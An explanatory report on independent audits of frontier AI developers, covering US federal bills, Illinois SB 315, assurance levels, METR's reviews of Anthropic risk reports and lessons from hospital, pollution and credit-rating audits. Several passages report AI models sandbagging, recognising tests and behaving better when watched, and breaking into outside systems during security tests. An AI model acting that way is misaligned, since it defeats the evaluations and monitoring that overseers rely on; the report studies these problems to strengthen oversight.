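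Verifiers have a reasonable case for some protection from liability. A firm with a few hundred staff could not pay the damages from a catastrophe, and insurers might refuse to cover it, so unlimited liability could leave developers with nobody to hire. But Congress could address this by capping damages, which would still leave a careless verifier with something to lose. Under the draft, which sets fines for developers but not for verifiers, the main penalty for a bad audit would be loss of the licence.

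The draft would require the director to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, with no exception for a verifier that had found the fault and told the developer to fix it. Cautious verifiers might therefore avoid the developers that most need examination.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors corrected that flaw when they reworked the draft's frontier provisions into a separate bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the bill on 23 July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a verifier keeps its licence if it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The table shows the other main changes.

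| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | Director of CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Who must hire one | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| When the duty begins | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first licence for a verifier with capacity to take on work |
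| Who sees the reports | CAISI and state attorneys general that opt in | The public also sees a redacted copy |
| Referral of an imminent catastrophic risk | To attorneys general within seven days | To the commerce secretary within 72 hours |

The new starting date addresses the shortage of auditors that other schemes have faced, because developers would not have to hire a verifier until one was available. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the AI industry.

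Smaller frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence, much as in Illinois. Only the largest companies would need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework itself was good enough.

This concentrates scrutiny on what Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, calls the "handful of companies" with the most powerful models. It also leaves verifiers with very few clients. If Aldermoor earned a third of its income from Larkfield, losing that contract after a critical report could ruin Aldermoor. Competition would then weaken Aldermoor's independence more than it improved its methods.

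The under secretary in charge of licensing would also be exposed to political pressure, because the commerce secretary would appoint them and the bill does not mention Senate confirmation. But the bill requires the under secretary to issue licensing rules within 180 days and to use public rulemaking procedures, which would make favouritism easier to detect.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill and that one of its top executives endorsed the plan for outside reviews. The company can afford the audits and would benefit from one set of federal rules, so its support shows that the bill is workable for a large developer, but not that it is strict enough.

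### The dispute over state laws

Both federal texts would preempt, or override, some state laws. Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

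The Tech Times headline overstates the effect of Section 121, which leaves in place general laws, such as those on fraud, and state rules on how companies deploy and use AI. It is harder to say where development ends. Illinois requires audits of how developers manage catastrophic risk, both when they train a model and when they release it, so a court might have to decide which parts of the law survived. The timing is also a problem, because the state laws would lose their force at once, while the federal audits might not start for a year.

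The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), states could not impose new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting. The summary names the laws of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) as targets. It does not name SB 813 or AB 1405, which might survive because they place duties on verifiers and auditors rather than on developers. However, a California designation would be worth less once a federal licence existed.

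Supporters want to spare developers different rules in each state. This makes sense for audits, since Larkfield trains one model for the whole country and a second audit of the same safeguards would add little. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress had agreed on them. That is a good argument for keeping state audits until federal ones have begun. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could take six months to write the licensing rules and then more time to choose a verifier, and the largest developers would have a further year to hire one.

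Congress has made little progress with either text. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later action by September. As of 17 September, no AI bill that had passed a House committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

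They would do so in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democrats could now demand stronger audit duties in exchange for preempting state laws, or refuse to preempt them. President Trump, who has favoured overriding state AI laws, could veto a bill that left them in place.

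### Private accreditation of US hospitals

American hospitals have worked under a similar arrangement for decades. A hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, must meet federal standards on matters such as infection control and nursing. It can ask state inspectors to check, or it can hire a private accreditor that the federal government has approved. If the accreditor approves the hospital, the government treats it as meeting the standards and normally does not do its own routine inspection.

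The largest hospital accreditor is the Joint Commission, a non-profit that associations of doctors and hospitals founded in 1951. The law that created Medicare in 1965 gave its accreditation special status. Congress ended that status in 2008, so the Joint Commission must now apply for federal approval like its competitors. Hospitals can therefore choose among several accreditors, much as developers could choose among verifiers.

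In a 2018 *BMJ* study, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues tested whether privately accredited hospitals had better results for patients. They compared 3,337 accredited hospitals, 2,847 of them accredited by the Joint Commission, with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. They used the records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six common types of surgery. They adjusted for differences between the patients, then compared deaths and readmissions within 30 days. They also compared how patients rated their care.

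| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patient rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths from medical conditions was too small to meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. Accredited hospitals had significantly fewer readmissions for medical conditions, but patients rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

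The researchers could not assign hospitals to one system or the other at random. State-inspected hospitals tend to be smaller and more rural, and adjusting for patients' illnesses may not remove every effect of these differences. The study also had no uninspected hospitals for comparison, so it cannot show whether inspection itself saves lives. It does suggest that private accreditors can replace government inspectors without making ordinary care noticeably worse, but it gives no sign of the large improvement in care that supporters of regulatory markets would hope to see.

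Average death rates are also a poor measure of whether accreditors catch dangerous faults in individual hospitals. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office reviewed 500 hospitals that state inspectors had checked after a Joint Commission survey. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed serious deficiencies in 123 of those. Some faults may have arisen between the two visits, but a gap of that size is hard to explain by timing alone. The Joint Commission changed its methods that year.

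Nobody would have known about the gap if the government had relied on the accreditors' own reports. CAISI could order another audit under section 112 to reproduce a verifier's findings, and the FRONTIER Act gives the new under secretary a similar power. Neither provision requires regular repeat checks on a sample of audits, so an official who was short of money or reluctant to embarrass a verifier might never order a repeat check.

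## Carrying out an audit

A licence or accreditation shows that a firm is fit to audit, but not how much it saw in a particular audit. An auditor that spends three weeks querying a model can support only a much weaker conclusion than one that spends six months inside the company.

### The steps in order

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, claims that its AI does not give useful help with cyberattacks, and hires Aldermoor, the invented auditor, to check. They first agree on the audit's scope, meaning the systems, risks and period it will cover. Larkfield suggests auditing its public chatbot, but its staff also use a research version without filters, and a business partner is trying out an early preview. An audit of the chatbot alone could be correct but still mislead anyone who took it as a verdict on the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness".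 They want auditors to consider four kinds of risk across the company: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Aldermoor next sets the criteria. It might define "useful help" as completing any of 50 specified steps in an attack, and require that the AI give such help in fewer than 1% of attempts. Aldermoor should choose its own measures where it can, because Larkfield would prefer tests that its models pass.

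The contract then sets out which systems, documents and staff Aldermoor can examine, and who settles disputes. If Larkfield refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it. Similarly, financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

Aldermoor now gathers evidence by reading incident reports, interviewing staff and rerunning a sample of Larkfield's own tests to check the reported results. Its testers also try to get the AI to help with attacks, with the filters on and off. They test the AI inside the software that customers use, since a model that refuses to plan an attack in a chat might still carry one out when software breaks the job into harmless-looking steps.

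Before finishing, Aldermoor shows Larkfield a draft. Larkfield can correct facts, for example by showing that a tester used a version it had already withdrawn, but it should have no say over the conclusion. Larkfield may also fix a fault then, which is good for the public but can hide what the auditor originally found. The evaluator METR (2026) faced a similar problem in May, when it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic was expected to revise. METR published one review of the original text and another that anticipated the changes, and recommended the first to readers.

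The final report gives the conclusion, the reasons for it, the access the auditors had and the limits of the conclusion. Larkfield's board gets the full text, and a regulator might too, while the public gets a summary or a redacted copy. The report should also state when it expires. Aldermoor's conclusion might lapse if Larkfield gave the chatbot new tools, loosened a filter or released a new model.

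### What each kind of access reveals

Anyone can test a released product and read what its developer publishes, and a single working attack found this way is enough to prove that a model is dangerous. Showing that a model is safe also requires switching off the filters and seeing what the company uses internally, which the public cannot do.

Developers can give evaluators private access to several versions of a model before release, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. METR (2026) had this kind of access in June, when it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR therefore relied partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from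 Anthropic when it judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, then test the worst it can do. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Researchers are still learning to interpret this activity, so these signs are more useful as a reason to investigate than as proof.

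Records and interviews show what the company does, which testing a model cannot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had cut from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. At Larkfield, an engineer might mention the research team's unguarded copy of the weights, which no document lists.

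Collecting records for an outsider can also expose faults before the outsider reads them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company discovered these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. There is little reason to suspect concealment, since Anthropic had disclosed the first three incidents voluntarily, but an auditor who relied on the original search would also have missed the fourth.

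### How auditors protect secrets

Each auditor with deep access is another person who could leak or lose a developer's secrets. Larkfield can reduce the risk by making Aldermoor's staff work in its offices on monitored laptops, and by showing the most sensitive files to only one or two of them, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Aldermoor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because Larkfield could use them to train its models to pass the tests. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside computer chips, could let Aldermoor run its tests without either side seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

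Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive findings. METR can disclose that it has made redactions and whether its findings depend on the redacted material.

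That right proved important within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

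Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which is much better than not knowing. But other experts might well interpret ambiguous evidence differently if they could see it. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

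| Level | What it requires | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a model; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safety documents | Abilities that only skilled testers could draw out; differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
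| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to model internals; samples of logs; interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampering with hardware before delivery |
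| AAL-4, very high | Permanent checks by several independent teams; inspections at short notice; records that reveal any tampering | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, Aldermoor would accept most of Larkfield's statements. At AAL-2, it would rely on evidence it had gathered itself, but would still assume that its samples were typical and that Larkfield was not trying to deceive it. At AAL-4, it would assume that Larkfield will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

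They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, though very uncertainly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Even the highest estimate would be small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so cost alone is a weak reason for a large developer to refuse an audit.

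The top two levels depend on tools and organisations that do not yet exist in the necessary form. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for how the company uses its computing power. Larkfield could hand over its usage records, but Aldermoor would need a reliable way to prove that they were complete and that a particular model came from the training run Larkfield described. AAL-4 would also need chips that can prove which software they have run. AAL-3 calls for a new arrangement in which several accredited firms work together for years under a body that can inspect the audit. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if major investment began soon.

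METR's access at Anthropic clearly goes beyond AAL-1. But six people probably could not monitor every model and account for all the company's computing power, as AAL-3 would require.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose Aldermoor checks Larkfield's claim about cyberattacks at AAL-1. Over three weeks, its staff send the chatbot 5,000 requests for help with attacks, and 20 (0.4%) succeed. Larkfield's documents describe a sensible process for approving new models. Aldermoor concludes that, in three weeks of testing through the API, it found no evidence that the chatbot exceeded the 1% limit. This conclusion is accurate, but it applies to only one system and depends on the testers' skill.

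Now suppose Aldermoor spends six months on an AAL-2 audit. It finds in the test logs that Larkfield ran its own pre-release test eight times and published only the best result. An engineer also mentions that the partner's preview has had no filter since March, and when Aldermoor tests the preview, 9% of requests succeed. Aldermoor concludes that the chatbot still meets the limit, that the preview does not, and that Larkfield's published results were misleading. A customer who had read only the AAL-1 report might have bought access to the preview believing that an auditor had found it safe.

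If Larkfield had secretly trained another model to carry out cyberattacks, both audits would probably have missed it. An honest AAL-2 report would therefore state that Aldermoor had assumed there were no secret training runs.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The bill, SB 315, passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws on AI developers.

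The Illinois Act covers models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It requires an audit only of a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the duty applies.

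From 2028, each of these companies must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The yearly audit examines whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and whether its internal controls and governance are effective. The auditor must explain any material deviation and recommend improvements where appropriate. The audit report must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

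The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The Act also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Morrison Foerster and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*) both say the copy sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general is also redacted. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so it will still exist if the attorney general investigates. But the redacted copy may not give officials a reason to investigate.

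Another law firm, Cooley (2026), warns developers that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. A developer that followed this advice too eagerly could withhold its most revealing documents from the auditor. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial would give companies time to fix faults and give auditors practice before their reports become public.

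No public body approves the auditors. The Act does not create a licence or register for them, and none of the three law firms describes any approval they must obtain before starting work. Larkfield would therefore be the first to decide whether Aldermoor was competent. The attorney general could later argue that it was not, and that Larkfield had failed to obtain the required audit. A court would then have to settle the dispute without an established standard for auditing frontier safety. Larkfield could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one, while Aldermoor could keep selling audits to other developers.

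Reports are also hard to compare because the Act does not set an assurance level. One auditor might spend months rerunning tests while another reads documents for a few weeks, and both could report substantial compliance. A California designation or accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 could help a developer choose an auditor, but Illinois requires neither. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to oversee auditors, but Illinois has not created one.

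Illinois could eventually accept a federal audit instead. The agency can designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's and include an independent audit requirement. Developers that comply with those rules would not need to meet the matching Illinois requirements separately.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the dangers of its models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. The supporting claims include that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved.

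METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. METR relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own work relatively lightweight. It had begun the review before Anthropic announced its new access for evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

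The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

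In its earlier May review, METR had also accepted Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of its reasoning. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but criticised the staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, partly because the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model could not do the work.

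METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a third review published in November, was based on much deeper access. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because this review covered a different risk from the October one, its less favourable finding cannot simply be attributed to better access.

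A certificate that recorded only whether the auditor agreed would have shown three passes and left out the reasons, which contained the useful information. If the risk was low mainly because the models were weak, a more capable model could make it high even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

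Auditors can partly address the problem of models recognising tests by building tests from real customer requests or examining records of what the model did in ordinary use. With access to the model's internals, they can also try to suppress the activity associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, harmful behaviour became somewhat more common in some tests. The method can therefore reveal harmful behaviour that ordinary testing misses, but auditors cannot be sure they have suppressed all the relevant activity.

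Models can also wrongly believe that they are in a test. In all four of Anthropic's security incidents, testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to real systems. Auditors therefore need to check that their tests are isolated from real systems, as well as whether the model finds them convincing.

This objection is strongest against claims about a model's intentions and weaker against claims about what it can do, because completing a difficult attack shows that the model is capable of it.

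### Results that soon go out of date

METR's May review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. A month later, METR was testing Mythos 5, which the review did not cover. The November review appeared almost four months after the date of the models it assessed. More thorough audits take longer, so they are likely to be more out of date when they appear.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. An auditor might examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to watch for changes in a model's settings. Illinois's yearly audit suits management and safety culture, which change slowly, but it could miss several new models released between audits.

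An easier precaution is to date the evidence clearly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March. Readers can see that the report does not cover a model from June. However, a date cannot show whether a newer model is more dangerous, so a regulator that wanted to know before release would still need another check.

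### Compliance mistaken for safety

An auditor can confirm that a company followed its rules even when the rules do little to prevent harm. Suppose Larkfield's framework promises to test every model with 100 standard questions, and Larkfield does so. It has complied, but a model could learn to answer those questions safely and still help with an attack that none of them mentions. Illinois's audit could have this problem because it focuses on compliance with the Act and the developer writes its own framework.

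In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". No one has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. Cotra still considers outside evaluators valuable, but thinks researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments without seeing the evidence behind them.

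This conflicts with the case for confidential audits, at least where experts still disagree about what the evidence means, as they do about whether a model might resist human control. For such claims, a developer could give a second evaluator the same access and let both publish their reasoning. The details would stay secret, but readers would at least learn whether two independent teams had drawn the same conclusion from them.

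## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Aldermoor, the invented auditor, would like Larkfield to hire it again next year. Larkfield chose Aldermoor, pays it and can switch to a rival after an unwelcome report, so each serious finding puts some of Aldermoor's future income at risk. In most audit markets, the audited company hires its auditor directly, and Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no exceptions. Illinois's audit law and the federal FRONTIER Act bill also let developers choose their auditors.

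An auditor under this pressure can usually help the client without lying, by calling a serious fault minor or agreeing to leave an awkward system out of the audit. It may not notice its own bias. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

### When honesty pays

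Different remedies can be compared using a simple model. Let F be the future profit Aldermoor gains by softening a report, p the chance that it is caught, and S what it would lose if caught, including its licence and other clients. If Aldermoor cared only about money, it would report honestly only when p × S was greater than F.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a soft report keeps a contract worth $2 million in profit over the next few years. Getting caught would cost Aldermoor $10 million, but the chance is only 5%, so the expected loss is $500,000, less than the profit from keeping the contract. Softening the report would become unprofitable on average if the chance of getting caught rose above 20%, or if the loss rose above $40 million.

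Random assignment lowers F. If an outside body decides who audits Larkfield, Larkfield cannot reward Aldermoor with the next contract, though it could still hint at consulting work. Say F falls to $300,000. Pooled funding, in which developers pay into a common fund that pays auditors a fixed fee, has little effect while Larkfield still chooses its auditor. Combined with assignment, it stops Larkfield from haggling or withholding payment. Inspection raises p, the chance of getting caught. Suppose inspectors repeat some of Aldermoor's work and p rises to 15%.

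| Arrangement (invented figures) | F | p × S | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield chooses and pays | $2 million | $0.5 million | No |
| A pool pays, but Larkfield chooses | $2 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Larkfield chooses and pays; inspectors repeat some work | $2 million | $1.5 million | No |
| Random assignment, paid from a pool | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | Yes, narrowly |
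| Random assignment, pool and inspection | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | Yes |

Without inspection, Larkfield could undo the benefit of random assignment by hinting at another $300,000 of consulting work, but it would have to offer far more if there were inspections. The model leaves out conscience and unconscious bias, and nobody knows the true values for AI audits. But p is probably low for claims about catastrophic risk, because a soft report may never come to light if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

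### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried all three remedies together in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, working with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had needed a yearly environmental audit. A private firm visited each plant in the study three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

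The existing rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the usual one. The new system had four parts:

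1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

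Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the usual system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

| Result | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Particulates: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
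| Particulates: back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just under the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracted less attention than a very low reading. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some readings still clustered just under the limit, which suggests that some auditors were still making up numbers.

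Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so better firms do not explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The researchers attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit.

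Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Two comparisons give some evidence about individual parts, but neither was randomised, so both are much weaker evidence than the main result. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, even though pollution at those plants seemed to be falling. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the usual system. The experiment does not show that a central fund would work without assignment, and the researchers expected plants to keep shopping for lenient auditors if it were tried.

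### How far the result applies to AI

In Gujarat, the same auditors became more honest when their incentives changed, and that finding is the most likely to carry over to AI. The method would be harder to copy. A second team in Gujarat could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney ten days later. An inspector could likewise rerun Aldermoor's 5,000 requests for help with cyberattacks on the same version of Larkfield's model, but would have no instrument for checking Aldermoor's opinion that Larkfield's managers take safety seriously.

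The number of companies matters too. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas a lottery among the few firms able to audit Larkfield might have only one entrant without a conflict of interest. The suspicious cluster of readings was visible because there were hundreds of plants, and half a dozen developers would be too few to produce such a pattern.

Auditors of frontier AI companies also need months to learn how each company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the cost of getting to know a client is high. The regulator in their study also punished plants, at least the worst ones. AI companies often leave serious findings unanswered, so a more honest report might not lead to a safer model unless someone could penalise the developer.

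### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating is a closer match in the number of firms, because three agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, dominate the market. Investors paid for ratings until around 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies and banks that issue bonds. By the 2000s, a bank selling mortgage securities could show a deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating.

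The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The fact that issuers paid for ratings cannot explain all of those downgrades, because the agencies also badly misjudged the housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that better isolate the effect of payment. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies, and found a wider gap where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, judged complex debt securities more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business.

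In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge up front, so that a bank could no longer collect free opinions and pay only for the one it liked. Two years later the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to deals, but the final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The commission never introduced assignment, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies, and nobody knows whether assignment would have worked in a market with three big firms.

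### Rules that limit the conflict

Most existing rules leave the client in charge of hiring and try to limit the damage.

| Remedy | Effect on the auditor's incentives | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on fees that depend on the result | Removes the most direct reward for a soft report | Financial audit | The next contract can still depend on the result |
| Limits on consulting | Lowers F | US auditors may not sell listed clients services such as bookkeeping | The audit fee may be enough to sway the auditor |
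| Rotation | Limits how long F lasts | EU companies of public interest must usually change audit firms after ten years | Each new auditor has to learn the company |
| Cooling-off periods | Makes a job with the client worth less | US audit staff must wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at a client | Discourages scarce experts from auditing |
| Fixed terms without renewal | Removes the threat of dismissal and the hope of renewal | The head of the US Government Accountability Office serves one 15-year term | A poor auditor is hard to replace |
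| Levies | Take the fee out of the client's hands | Listed companies fund the PCAOB | Little use if the client still chooses |
| Assignment by a public body | Removes most of F | The Gujarat experiment | Needs enough auditors and an impartial body |

A ban on payment that depends on results would fit the conflict-of-interest criteria that California's agency must write under SB 813. The ban would stop Larkfield from offering Aldermoor $1 million for a pass and $200,000 for a fail. But Larkfield could still pay the same flat fee either way and hire someone else next year, which would leave nearly all of F in place. The ban is worth having because it has almost no downside, but it would not have changed much in Gujarat, where plants could choose an obliging auditor.

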